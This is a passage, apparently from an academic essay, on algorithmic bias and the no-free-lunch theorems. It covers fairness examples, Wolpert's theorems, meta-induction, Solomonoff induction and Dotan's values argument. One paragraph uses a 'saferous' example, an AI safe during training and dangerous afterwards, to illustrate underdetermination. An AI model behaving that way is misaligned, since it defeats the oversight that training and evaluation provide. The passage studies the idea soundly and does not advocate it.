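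The boards had complete lists of their pupils, so there was no sampling bias, and the only data to "fix" were the children's surnames. Stinson also once supervised a university exam in a hall reserved for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. This sorting did no harm, because the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others. In Toronto, the harm required both late hiring and alphabetical order. Using that order to decide who got a teacher first was unfair, and drawing lots would have spread the delay evenly in expectation.

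This supports a narrower claim than Stinson's conclusion that algorithms "can be biased in all relevant senses". A rule considered apart from any task is not socially biased, but once it has a task, its mathematics can determine who loses. Stinson mentions *k*-means, a standard method that divides data into *k* clusters by placing *k* centres as close as possible to the points overall. A simplified version could decide where to build two clinics. Suppose 50 people live at kilometre 0 of a road, 50 at kilometre 10 and five at kilometre 20. Building the clinics at 0 and 10 keeps the total distance travelled to a minimum of 50 kilometres, but the five people at the end do all the travelling. The data are complete and the calculation is correct, but the result depends on the decision to minimise the total distance. A planner who wanted to limit the longest journey would build elsewhere.

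The five may not have been wronged, since a city with money for only two clinics might be able to defend its choice. But it has to defend the choice as a policy, and correct arithmetic is not enough. Stinson makes the same point about maximising average accuracy, a common aim in machine learning that tends to serve the majority. The British grading algorithm used every school's past results, yet it could not predict the top grade for a pupil whose school had never produced one. Stinson thinks the greatest danger in calling algorithms neutral is that people can exploit the illusion of neutrality, and gives the example of Stanford's hospital, which blamed "the algorithm" when doctors treating Covid patients missed the first round of vaccinations.

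Writing out the definitions shows that the argument about scans also fails. A scanner may record every body accurately, so that its measurements are unbiased, but a program trained on those images may still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Aquino and colleagues cite a program for diagnosing skin cancer that was trained mainly on images of light skin and was about half as accurate on African-American patients.

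### "All learning needs bias, so unfair bias is unavoidable"

A third argument starts from Mitchell's point that a learner cannot generalise without an inductive bias. Hellström and colleagues come close to making this argument. They add that, according to a tradition in the philosophy of interpretation, human understanding also needs some form of prejudice. They say that people call a lending system discriminatory if it treats groups differently, but that different treatment is "inevitable and rather the main purpose" of such a system. They also say that rejecting people with very low incomes is "technically" the same as rejecting people for their ethnicity.

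Others go on to conclude that bias is little cause for concern. Aquino and colleagues call this the "bias-apologist" view, which a small group of their interviewees held. A screening manager said that "obviously an algorithm will have biases as a human has biases", but that one can measure the algorithm's biases. An entrepreneur asked whether doctors weren't biased too. This can be a reasonable argument for using a program instead of a doctor if "bias" means the same thing for both and somebody has checked that patients fare better with the program. Even then, it gives no reason to leave the program's bias uncorrected.

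The strongest version of the argument starts from the premise that a learner has to prefer some rules to others that fit its data equally well. Different rules make mistakes about different people, and no preference will spread the mistakes evenly over every possible group. The conclusion is that every learner disadvantages somebody, and that it is unreasonable to blame anyone for this because it is unavoidable.

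Much of this is true. In any real test, some group will do worse than average, such as people born on a Tuesday. But nobody calls a small chance difference between birthdays unfair. Inferring "some group suffers unfair bias" from "some group has more errors" requires a moral premise about which differences matter, and Mitchell's argument doesn't contain one. Hellström and colleagues avoid the bad conclusion because they supply this premise, adding that income and ethnicity differ because society regards discrimination by ethnicity as unfair.

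The argument also depends on the false premise that every *useful* inductive bias is unfair. Suppose a bank's records contain only people from group A with steady incomes, all of whom repaid, and people from group B without steady incomes, all of whom defaulted. The rules "lend to people with steady incomes" and "lend to group A" fit these records equally well, but they give different results for an applicant from group B with a steady income. The bank has to prefer one rule to decide on that applicant, but either preference would let it decide. So the need for an inductive bias does not explain or excuse a decision to lend by group.

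Adding inductive bias can reduce social bias. Hellström and colleagues describe a learner that may choose only from rules with equal error rates for two groups. Suppose group A makes up 80 per cent of applicants. One rule is wrong about 4 per cent of group A and 12 per cent of group B, for an overall error rate of 5.6 per cent. Another is wrong about 7 per cent of each group. An unrestricted learner will choose the first rule because it makes fewer errors. The restriction strengthens the inductive bias by removing that rule from the hypothesis class. The resulting model has less social bias by this standard, but its overall error rate is 1.4 percentage points higher.

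A defender might cite the proofs that a risk score must usually fail at least one fairness standard. These proofs show that some bias is unavoidable, but for reasons unrelated to what learners need. The same conflict between standards would arise for a judge who rated defendants by intuition, or for an oracle that knew each person's exact probability of reoffending. People can also still meet the one standard they think most important.

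### Defending biased AI without the switch

Fabi and Hagendorff also argue that AI needs more bias, but they first distinguish inductive bias, human cognitive biases and the unfair "machine biases" of the fairness literature. They then give different arguments for different proposals, one of which is to build human mental shortcuts into learning programs as inductive biases. They argue that when data are scarce or conditions change quickly, a simple rule based on the most relevant information can predict better than a complex model, and they cite forecasts of infectious disease as an example. Experiments can test this claim about accuracy.

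Fabi and Hagendorff's other proposal is to choose training data that show ethically desirable behaviour, even if the data then misrepresent the population. They defend this kind of sampling bias on moral grounds rather than deriving it from the needs of learners. Hagendorff (2021), in *Linking Human And Machine Behavior*, gives the example of hiring firefighters. The job requires lifting heavy weights, so a fair test of strength will select more men than women. Hagendorff thinks such a bias is acceptable if it is critical to a legitimate task. Readers may dispute how much weight a firefighter must lift, or who should decide which behaviour is desirable, but the premises they would be disputing are explicit. Fabi and Hagendorff use "neutrality" more loosely, which weakens their paper. They call neutrality a myth partly because perfect fairness is impossible, but that does not show that developers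 can't be neutral in some narrower, specified way.

### When one bias causes another

Someone accused of switching senses can reply that the switch is harmless because one kind of bias causes the other. This is a good reply when the causal claim is true, as it was, at least in part, for PULSE. People often say "bias in, bias out" as if the claim were true in general, but Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that data from prejudiced decision-makers can produce the opposite bias.

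Their main example is police searches. Suppose half of the pedestrians in each of two racial groups look nervous and half look calm. Forty per cent of the nervous pedestrians and 10 per cent of the calm ones carry contraband, so the overall rate is 25 per cent in both groups. Officers notice who looks nervous but don't record it. They search white pedestrians only if they look nervous but, out of prejudice, search every Black pedestrian. A program then learns from their records, which include race.

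| What the program learns to predict | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, from people the police searched | 25% | 40% | Reverses the officers' bias |
| Whether an officer would search the person | 100% | 50% | Repeats it |
| Contraband, counting everyone unsearched as carrying none | 25% | 20% | Repeats it |

If the police then used the program in the first row to search everyone with a predicted risk above 30 per cent, they would search every white pedestrian and no Black ones. The officers' prejudice made the records of Black pedestrians more representative, while the records of white pedestrians covered only the nervous half. Rambachan and Roth apply the same reasoning to a loan officer who holds one group to a higher standard. The few members who get loans will be unusually reliable, so a program trained on their repayments may come to favour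 the group.

The theorem depends on the decision-maker seeing something that is not in the data, and on accurate records of what the searches found. If officers planted evidence, the program could still inherit their bias. Rambachan and Roth do not claim that reversal is the usual outcome. They show that the argument "the data came from biased people, so the program is biased against the same group" is missing a premise about who got into the records and what the program learned to predict.

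When a gap between two groups' scores has several causes, one can try to measure how much each contributes. An appendix to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) divides the gap into four parts: the choice of outcome to predict, the choice of input variables, the training procedure, and the structural disadvantage that remains. Suppose the groups would differ by 5 points on a perfect measure of what a bank cares about. The gap grows to 9 points when the bank substitutes a more convenient outcome, to 11 when it uses only the variables it has, and to 15 in the trained model. The choice of outcome then accounts for 4 points, the input variables for 2, the training procedure for 4, and structural disadvantage for 5. But the training part combines the effects of the data the bank collected and the method it trained with, so this division would not have settled the argument between LeCun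 and his critics.

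## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

A bank that gives equal weight to every rule that fits its records can only guess about kinds of borrower it has never seen. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result from one bank to all learners and all problems. David Wolpert proved the best-known version in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). For any two learners, there are, loosely speaking, "as many" problems on which the first does better on new cases as there are on which the second does, even if the second seems absurd. The "lunch" is an advantage over other learners, and it would be free if it required no assumptions about the problem.

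### Every learner is wrong half the time

Suppose there are finitely many kinds of case, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner is trained on a fixed set of these kinds and tested only on the others. Wolpert proved that every learner has an error rate of exactly one half when averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight.

The bank's five records, in which three kinds of borrower defaulted and two repaid, show why. A "majority" learner predicts the more common label, default, for every new case, while a "minority" learner predicts the rarer one, repayment. The three unseen kinds of borrower can be labelled in eight ways, all consistent with the records.

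| How many of the three unseen kinds default | Number of labellings | Majority learner's errors in each | Minority learner's errors in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 12 out of 24 | 12 out of 24 |

Any other learner also gets 12 wrong, because four of the eight labellings give each unseen kind one label and four give it the other. The five records could have been labelled in 32 ways, and each would have left eight labellings with the same even split. The average error rate over all 256 labellings is therefore also one half. The same argument works for any number of kinds, as long as some remain unseen.

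A learner that adapts as it goes is still subject to the no-free-lunch result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who tries to predict on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. A learner here is a list of guesses, one for each of the seven possible pasts: no earlier days, two possible first days and four possible pairs of days. There are 2⁷ = 128 such learners and eight possible histories. For any learner, each pattern of right and wrong guesses occurs in exactly one history. Every learner therefore makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. Over the eight histories, someone who expects yesterday's result to continue does exactly as well as someone who expects it to reverse.

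The theorem depends on how one scores predictions. If tests could include cases the learner had already seen, a learner that memorised its records would beat one that ignored them. The loss function also matters. With labels of 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25, while answering 0 or 1 has an average squared loss of 0.5 under Wolpert's equal weighting. The advantage of answering 0.5 comes only from hedging, since that learner ignores the data. A companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, is about the senses in which some learners have an advantage without further assumptions.

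### A world with nothing to learn

Giving every labelling the same weight is itself an assumption. If each of the 256 labellings has a probability of 1/256, the labels behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the records give no information about the unseen kinds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and others, who called this a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". George Boole made a similar observation in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag.

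Weighting all labellings equally also implies definite beliefs about the world. With 1,000 unseen kinds of borrower, more than 99.8 per cent of labellings have a default rate between 45 and 55 per cent. A bank that used equal weights would therefore be nearly certain that the default rate among these kinds was in that range, even if every borrower in its records had repaid.

One could instead treat every overall default rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After three defaults in five records, the probability that the next kind defaults would be (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 57 per cent, so the bank would have learned from the records. Both priors are uniform, but over different things. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up on the uniform distribution as an objective expression of ignorance.

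Wolpert denies relying on a belief that the real world is uniform. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he describes the uniform average over all labellings as a mathematical tool for comparing learners. Saying that the real world is not uniform does not show which learner suits it. Wolpert also gives a theorem that averages over all possible *priors* instead of all labellings, and again no learner has the advantage.

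The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2023) argues in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that this only moves the assumption up a level, because an even average over priors is another uniform prior. For every prior that gives one labelling a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, there is one with the numbers reversed. So averaging evenly over all the ways to divide probability among eight labellings gives each labelling a probability of one eighth.

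Schurz is right about the mathematics, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that Wolpert must justify the equal weights. But Wolpert's challenge remains, because rejecting a uniform prior does not establish which other prior to adopt.

### For every learner, some problem it cannot solve

A weaker theorem, in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, does not assume equal weights. It applies to learners that see no more than half of the possible cases. Every such learner has an expected error of at least about a quarter on some problem that another learner solves perfectly. The error is measured over all cases, including those the learner has already seen.

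Suppose the bank has records of four of its eight kinds of borrower. Across all possible labellings, any learner will mislabel an average of two of the other four kinds, which is a quarter of all eight. Its error must therefore be at least a quarter on at least one labelling. A learner that always gives that labelling, whatever the data, would make no mistakes on it. The proof weights all labellings equally to calculate the average, but this doesn't imply anything about which problems are likely.

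The philosopher Hilary Putnam used another method in 1963, which Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction*. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence that makes it wrong at every step by always choosing the digit to which it assigns the lower probability. But this procedure is also a program, so a second program could predict every digit correctly.

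| | Wolpert's theorem | The weaker theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What it says | All learners have the same average error | Every learner fails on some problem that another learner solves |
| Weights on problems | Equal, or symmetrical in a similar way | None |
| Errors that count | Those on unseen cases | Those on all cases, in the textbook version |
| Limit on the data | Some cases remain unseen | At most half of the cases seen, in the textbook version |

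The weaker theorem is enough to show that every learner needs an inductive bias that will fail somewhere, but not that all learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention results by Gordon Belot in which, for every learner, another succeeds wherever the first does and in some further situations. In that setting, some learners are better than others, but none is best.

### Why cross-validation beats its opposite

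Wolpert applies his theorem to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners. Cross-validation trains each learner on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the most errors. The theorem implies that the two methods are equally good on average.

Wolpert applies both methods to a choice between the majority and minority learners. If all cases have the same label, cross-validation picks the majority learner and is always right, while anti-cross-validation is always wrong. But the averages have to balance, so anti-cross-validation must beat guessing under some other priors. Wolpert shows that cross-validation does worse than guessing under at least one of these.

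Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the theorems treat a learner as a function of the data alone, whereas many standard methods also take a model, such as a hypothesis class or a prior. The model contains the inductive bias, and the user supplies a different model for each problem. We can then ask whether the method makes good use of that model.

One such method is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule in the hypothesis class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the class contains |*F*| rules and there are *n* training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

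√(ln|*F*| / 2*n*).

For the bank's 27 conjunctions and 1,000 records, this is about 4 percentage points. If the best conjunction misclassifies 10 per cent of applicants and the worst misclassifies 80 per cent, the method will on average misclassify no more than 14 per cent. The opposite method, which picks the conjunction with the most errors, will misclassify at least 76 per cent.

A similar result covers a simple form of cross-validation that trains *m* learners on half of *n* records and tests them on the other half. Its expected error is at most √(ln *m* / *n*) above that of the best learner. With two learners and 1,000 records, the difference is at most 2.6 percentage points. The expected error of anti-cross-validation is at most the same amount below that of the worst learner.

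These guarantees hold for any labelling, but they assume that past and future cases are independent draws from the same population. They are consistent with Wolpert's theorem because cross-validation can gain only from a difference between the learners it compares. If coin tosses determine the labels and there are very many unseen cases, almost every rule is wrong on about half of them, so choosing the best rule gains almost nothing. Anti-cross-validation can beat cross-validation only when the recorded cases are misleading about the rest. This is unlikely when the records are a large random sample that covers only a small part of all possible cases.

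Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect their answer to David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction. Hume argued that logic cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, and that arguing for this from experience would be circular. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that Hume had confused two claims. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but that doesn't mean they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". Similarly, every book has an author, but no single author wrote them all. So a bank has to defend its assumptions about borrowers, not a principle about the whole universe.

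This answer explains why some methods are better than others, but not which model the bank should supply. If the hypothesis class contains only bad rules, empirical risk minimisation will find the best of those. Evidence for a better class would rest on earlier inferences, which had their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this eventually leads back to Hume's problem. They also acknowledge that their distinction between method and model is harder to draw for deep neural networks, where nobody chooses a clearly stated model.

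### How simple are real datasets?

If the uniform average describes a world of coin tosses, one can check whether real data look like coin tosses. Goldblum and colleagues did this in a paper first posted in 2023. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given language that produces the data. Very few sequences have a program much shorter than themselves. At most about one in half a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more, and each further bit halves that limit.

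Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many real datasets far more than random labels could be compressed, even after counting the size of the network and the decompression program. This let them reject, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels came from a uniform distribution. The networks are now several generations old, but better compression could only strengthen this finding.

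They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If labels are random and there are enough of them, with high probability no classifier much smaller than the dataset can fit the labels noticeably better than guessing. On this account, learning is impossible because random data can't be compressed.

Many engineers had concluded from Wolpert's theorem that each problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum and colleagues disagreed, partly because a single program can try many learners and select one by cross-validation. The formula above supports them because it shows that when a program uses 10,000 records to choose among 1,000 learners, the expected error of its choice is at most 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the best learner.

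This is good evidence that the datasets people collect are not random. It supports preferring simple rules on the next dataset only if that dataset resembles the earlier ones, and assuming that it does is again an inference from past to future.

### Can past success justify a method?

Schurz answers Hume differently, with meta-induction, which means relying on prediction methods according to their past success. In the long run, meta-induction is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best available method, so it will fail if every available method does.

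Copying the current leader does not always achieve this. Suppose forecaster A is right only on odd days and forecaster B only on even days. An imitator follows whichever has been right more often, choosing B if they are tied. On day 1 they are tied, so the imitator follows B, but A is right. On day 2 the imitator follows A, but B is right. They are now tied again, so the pattern repeats and the imitator is wrong every day, although each forecaster is right half the time.

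A weighted mixture of forecasts is safer. Sterkenburg gives a short proof for log loss, where a forecast that gave probability *p* to what happened has a loss of −log₂ *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 0.25 gives 2 bits. If a mixture starts with weight *w* on some forecaster, the probability it gives to any whole sequence of events is at least *w* times the probability that forecaster gave. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits higher than the forecaster's. With two forecasters of equal weight, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most 1 bit higher than the better forecaster's, on any sequence of any length. Schurz's preferred method also weights forecasters by past success.

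This seems to be a free lunch, and Wolpert agrees. The no-free-lunch theorems compare the average performance of each learner separately, whereas these guarantees concern the gap between learners on the same problem. Suppose learner A makes 2, 6, 6 and 6 errors on four problems and learner B makes 5 on each. Both average 5, but A is never more than 1 error worse than B, while B is 3 errors worse than A on the first problem.

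Wolpert and Schurz disagree about whether this is a reason to prefer A. Wolpert says it isn't under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, where only expected loss matters. He also thinks the guarantees offer little support for actual science, since scientists usually compare just a few theories and seldom switch between them. Schurz replies that Wolpert's uniform prior gives zero probability to all the infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods. He argues that it makes no sense to rule these out in advance, because they are the only worlds in which intelligent prediction can succeed, and preparing for them leads to a small loss in the short run.

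Wolpert also objects that under some priors an "anti-inductive" method, which follows the forecasters with the worst records, will do better than meta-induction. Schurz accepts this but says the guarantee covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. Once the anti-inductive method is in the pool, meta-induction will learn to follow it wherever it performs best.

Schurz's argument justifies using track records to avoid ignoring a better available method. This advantage requires no assumption about nature. But Hume asked for a reason to expect predictions to succeed, and the argument does not provide one.

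### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove that the theorem also applies to a learner that tries to get its inductive bias from experience with other problems. Suppose the bank has worked in 100 countries, learned the full labelling of all eight kinds of borrower in each, and found that every labelling was a conjunction. Each of the 256 possible labellings for the next country still occurs in the same number of the 101-country sequences that fit this experience. The proof is the original counting argument, with each country treated as a single case whose "label" is one of the 256 labellings.

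The same problem applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a rule that turns any number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A creature survives a test only if its rule returns the number it was given. If the original population contains every possible rule in equal proportion, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive tests on 4, 8 and 11 will pass a test on a new number, which is no better than chance. For natural selection to produce creatures that generalise, the population must start with more of some rules than others.

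Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for what is *accessible* from the information one already has. They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest instructions for obtaining something. For example, the instructions for obtaining *Hamlet* can be a short command if one has an internet connection, but must include the whole text if one has no access to a copy. Similarly, a forecasting method that uses installed software is accessible, while one that contains next year's sports results is not.

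Their formal version builds on Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that mixes the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. They give the programs access to a store of everything the learner already knows. The resulting predictor's total loss can exceed a rival's by at most a fixed constant plus the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the store lacks. If it takes 20 extra bits to specify the rival, the predictor loses at most about 20 bits to it plus the constant, even over a million predictions. They also prove that no short program can be expected to create such information.

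This guarantee is of the same kind as Schurz's but covers a much larger pool of methods. It ensures only that no realistic alternative will predict much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. No computer can carry out the method exactly, although Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate it. The guarantee also applies only to log loss. If the predictor has to answer 0 or 1 instead of giving a probability, a sequence like Putnam's makes it wrong every time, while at least one of two simple strategies, always answering 0 or always answering 1, would be right at least half the time.

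The length of a program, like that of a rule, depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this older objection against Goldblum's team, asking "low complexity relative to what, and why?" They adapt an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to AI safety, defining "saferous" as "safe during training and dangerous afterwards". Every safe response in training is also saferous, so the training data fit both descriptions. "Safe" seems simpler, but in a language where "saferous" is a basic word, "safe" would have to be defined as "saferous during training and the opposite afterwards".

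The objection applies to Solomonoff induction in general. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any way of acting can count as optimal if the language is chosen to fit it. The 2026 paper also shows that averaging over all suitable languages does not help, because the average is equivalent to using one of them.

The standard reply, described in *Realism about the external world* (2026), is to rely only on conclusions that hold for every such language. For example, after a long enough run of 1s, every version will predict another 1. This works in the long run because a program can translate one language into another. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, changing the language adds at most about 1,000 bits of loss, which matters little over a million predictions but could change every prediction in a run of 100.

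Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a learner should include every language it knows in its store of information, so that using any of them requires only a short pointer instead of a full translator. The basic machine that reads the store must still be chosen, and they suggest people could agree on one that keeps the constants small. Their reply makes the choice of language depend less on taste, but a language can be familiar without being suited to the next problem. In the safety example, people know the word "safe" and can define "saferous" in a few more words, so both are easy to express. Training alone cannot rule out either, and the ideal predictor would have to give each some probability.

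## Do the no-free-lunch theorems show that learners need values?

Philosophers of science have long debated which considerations may count in deciding whether a theory is true. According to the "value-free ideal", only epistemic values, which are aims tied to finding the truth, may count. Thomas Kuhn's list of them includes accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Under this ideal, non-epistemic values, such as reducing poverty or making money, may influence which questions scientists study but not which answers they accept.

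In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) uses the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that nobody can meet this ideal. The argument also matters outside science, because the theorems apply to every learner, including a bank's lending program. If the argument succeeds, learners need moral, social or practical values for the same reason that they need an inductive bias.

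### Dotan's argument

Earlier critics of the value-free ideal often described cases in which non-epistemic values had influenced scientists. Dotan's *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values* mentions two objections to this approach. The cases may show only that scientists are sometimes imperfect. They also tend to come from practical or politically charged fields, such as environmental studies, so they may not generalize to more theoretical fields. A theorem about all learning algorithms seems to avoid both objections. If it shows that choosing a theory requires non-epistemic values, even a flawless reasoner would need them in any field.

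The argument has three premises:

1. If we assume nothing about a problem beyond what the data record, all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy. Accuracy therefore gives us no reason to prefer one of them.
2. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, can be justified only through accuracy. If accuracy cannot separate the hypotheses, neither can they.
3. We still have to choose, and non-epistemic values are the natural way to do so.

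Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values are essential to choosing theories.

The bank with eight kinds of borrower illustrates this. Eight labellings fit its five records. In one, all three unseen kinds of borrower default, and in another, they all repay. Averaged over the eight possibilities, each labelling is wrong about one and a half of the three kinds. Suppose the bank prefers the first labelling because it is a simple conjunction. Dotan would ask why simplicity should matter. "Simple rules tend to be accurate" is an assumption about borrowers, and the bank was supposed to be making none. According to the argument, the bank would naturally settle the matter by something like a wish to help poor applicants or to protect its savers.

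In practice nobody gives every possibility equal weight. Dotan knows this, but holds that values remain essential even when we restrict the possibilities, since the restriction needs its own justification.

### Do all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy?

In *Non‑epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, Sikorski and Liu (2025) deny that the theorems entail that "all hypotheses have the same average expected error". Wolpert stated his theorem for pairs of learning algorithms. Dotan's conference abstract also refers to *ways of choosing* hypotheses, but the argument above requires a claim about the hypotheses themselves.

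This objection is weaker than it looks, because we can treat any hypothesis as a learner that gives the same answers whatever the data. The averages then apply to hypotheses too, but they do not measure how likely a hypothesis is to be true. "Every borrower repays" is false, because it contradicts three of the bank's records. Its expected error on the unseen kinds is still one half, the same as for a rule that fits all five records, because Wolpert's theorem covers only errors on unseen cases. Dotan can answer by comparing only hypotheses that fit the data. These are equally likely to be true if every labelling of the unseen kinds has the same weight, but may not be with other weights.

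In a set of lecture slides, Sterkenburg uses a shorter version of the oatmeal example to show where the weights enter. With only two days there are four possible histories, and every learner makes no errors in one of them, one error in two and two errors in the remaining one. This count involves no probabilities. To say that every learner has an *expected* error of one half, one must also assume that all four histories are equally probable.

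Other weights can break the tie without changing the counts. Suppose the two histories in which both days are alike each have a probability of 40 per cent, and the other two 10 per cent. One learner predicts a tasty breakfast on the first day and then predicts that the second day will match the first. Its expected error is 35 per cent. Another makes the same first prediction but then predicts a change, and its expected error is 65 per cent. So Dotan needs a reason for choosing weights that produce a tie. The reason offered is that equal weights express the absence of any assumption.

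### The cube factory

The philosopher Bruce Rushing argued against that reason in 2022 with a puzzle about Reggie, a data scientist at a factory that makes cubes. Reggie knows only that no cube has sides longer than 2 centimetres. On three successive days, customers ask about the size of a cube, and each time Reggie gives every possible answer the same probability.

| What the customer asks about | Possible answers | Probability of the smallest size |
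|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | Up to 1 cm, or 1 to 2 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | Four ranges, each 1 cm² wide | 1/4 |
| Volume | Eight ranges, each 1 cm³ wide | 1/8 |

A cube has sides of at most 1 centimetre exactly when its faces have an area of at most 1 square centimetre and its volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre. Reggie has therefore given three different probabilities to the same fact. This puzzle is a version of Bertrand's paradox, an old objection to the "principle of indifference", the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally probable if we know nothing that distinguishes them.

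The same problem can arise in the bank example. If each unseen kind of borrower either repays or defaults, with equal weights, then "they all repay" and "they all default" have the same expected accuracy. But the bank might instead record whether borrowers repay early, repay on time, repay late or default. With equal weights on these four outcomes, predicting repayment has an expected accuracy of three quarters, and predicting default has one of one quarter. Redescribing the outcomes changes the probabilities and breaks the tie on which Dotan's argument depends.

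Rushing concludes that Dotan faces a dilemma. If no description of the problem is better than the others, equal weights lead to contradictory probabilities. If one description is right, choosing it is already an assumption about the problem. Dotan then loses the reason for using equal weights, which was to avoid making any assumptions.

Rushing also considers several ways to avoid the contradiction. Symmetry arguments might single out one description of the cubes, but they fail for a similar puzzle about mixing wine and water. Another is to use a no-free-lunch theorem that requires equal weights only within groups of labellings that have the same number of each label. Rushing replies that redescribing the problem changes these groups too, so the contradiction returns. A simpler difficulty is that this theorem concerns search, and weights that meet its condition do not make all predictions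 equally good. One example is the prior that treats every overall default rate as equally likely, which lets a bank learn from its records.

Dotan might say instead that non-epistemic values decide which description to use. Someone who hoped for small cubes could describe them by length, the description that makes small cubes most probable. Rushing answers that this begs the question, because one can also choose a description for the sake of accuracy. For example, a bank can decide whether to count late repayment separately by looking at how its borrowers behave.

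### An argument without equal weights

The dilemma defeats the claim that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, but Dotan doesn't need that claim. As Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning*, revised in December 2025, Dotan's argument needs only the claim that accuracy must be supplemented by further assumptions. The weaker theorem, that every learner fails on some problem that another can solve, is enough to support this claim and involves no weights.

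Rushing also discusses theorems of this weaker kind. He thinks they would support Dotan only if we had reason to believe that our best methods fail in the world we live in, and he sees no good reason to believe this. Most people would agree. But the claim that our best methods do not fail in our world is an assumption that goes beyond the data, and the weaker theorem shows only that we need some such assumption.

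The retreat weakens Dotan's further claim that the challenge from the theorems is distinct from Hume's problem of induction and from other forms of underdetermination. Wolpert (2020), by contrast, holds that the theorems can loosely be seen as formalising worries that go back at least to Hume. Sterkenburg thinks that a no-free-lunch result merely makes underdetermination more precise, and that Dotan's argument has essentially the same core as Johnson's in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, which starts from underdetermination directly. This seems right once the equal weights are dropped, because Dotan's challenge differed from the older one mainly in claiming that all hypotheses are equally accurate.

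### Facts can fill the gap

If data and the aim of accuracy are not enough, something else has to guide the choice. Dotan considers two candidates, general epistemic virtues and non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg's main reply is that a factual belief about the subject is a third candidate.

In one of his examples, adapted from the philosopher John Norton, a chemist has examined the crystals in one sample of a salt and wants to know whether other samples have the same crystalline form. The chemist cannot tell from the data alone, but chemists have a principle, named after René-Just Haüy, that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. Suppose the chemist is 95 per cent sure of this principle, and thinks that if it is false, the next sample has an even chance of matching the first. The probability of a match is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. The chemist needs this belief about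 crystals to make the prediction, but can hold it without any view about what is good for society.

People can build beliefs of this kind into learning programs. Le Cun and colleagues built their digit reader on the belief that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere. A bank might restrict its program to rules about income and credit history because these predicted repayment in other cities. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's terms, each belief goes into the model that the user supplies to a general learning method.

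Dotan's premise about the other epistemic virtues does not rule out such beliefs. Simplicity may well be worth having only because it leads to accuracy, but as Sterkenburg says, it is unclear what it would mean for a belief about crystals or borrowers to "reduce to" accuracy. The chemist uses the belief to predict accurately, so the motive for using it is epistemic.

The premise is also only partly right about simplicity. Sterkenburg notes that a small hypothesis class provably helps a learner find nearly the best rule in that class, whether or not the world is simple. Suppose a bank has a million past loans and records thirty yes/no features of each borrower. If it considers only conjunctions of these features, the expected error of the rule it chooses will be at most 0.4 percentage points above that of the best conjunction. If it considers every possible labelling, the same formula gives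 a limit of over 1,900 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer a small class for the sake of accuracy, without assuming that simple rules are true. But the guarantee requires past and future borrowers to come from the same population, and the bank needs some belief about borrowers to expect even the best conjunction to be accurate.

### From "needs assumptions" to "needs values"

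Dotan is right that a learner needs some assumption that its data do not supply, but it does not follow that the assumption has to be moral, social or practical. An assumption such as "repayment depends on income and credit history" would do, provided it is specific enough to yield predictions.

A moral principle alone would not even give a learner grounds for a prediction. "Banks should help people who are trying to buy a first home" does not imply that such people will repay. A bank could adopt the principle as a policy and lend to them while predicting that most will default. To get a prediction of repayment from the principle, the bank would have to add a factual claim, and the prediction would depend on that claim.

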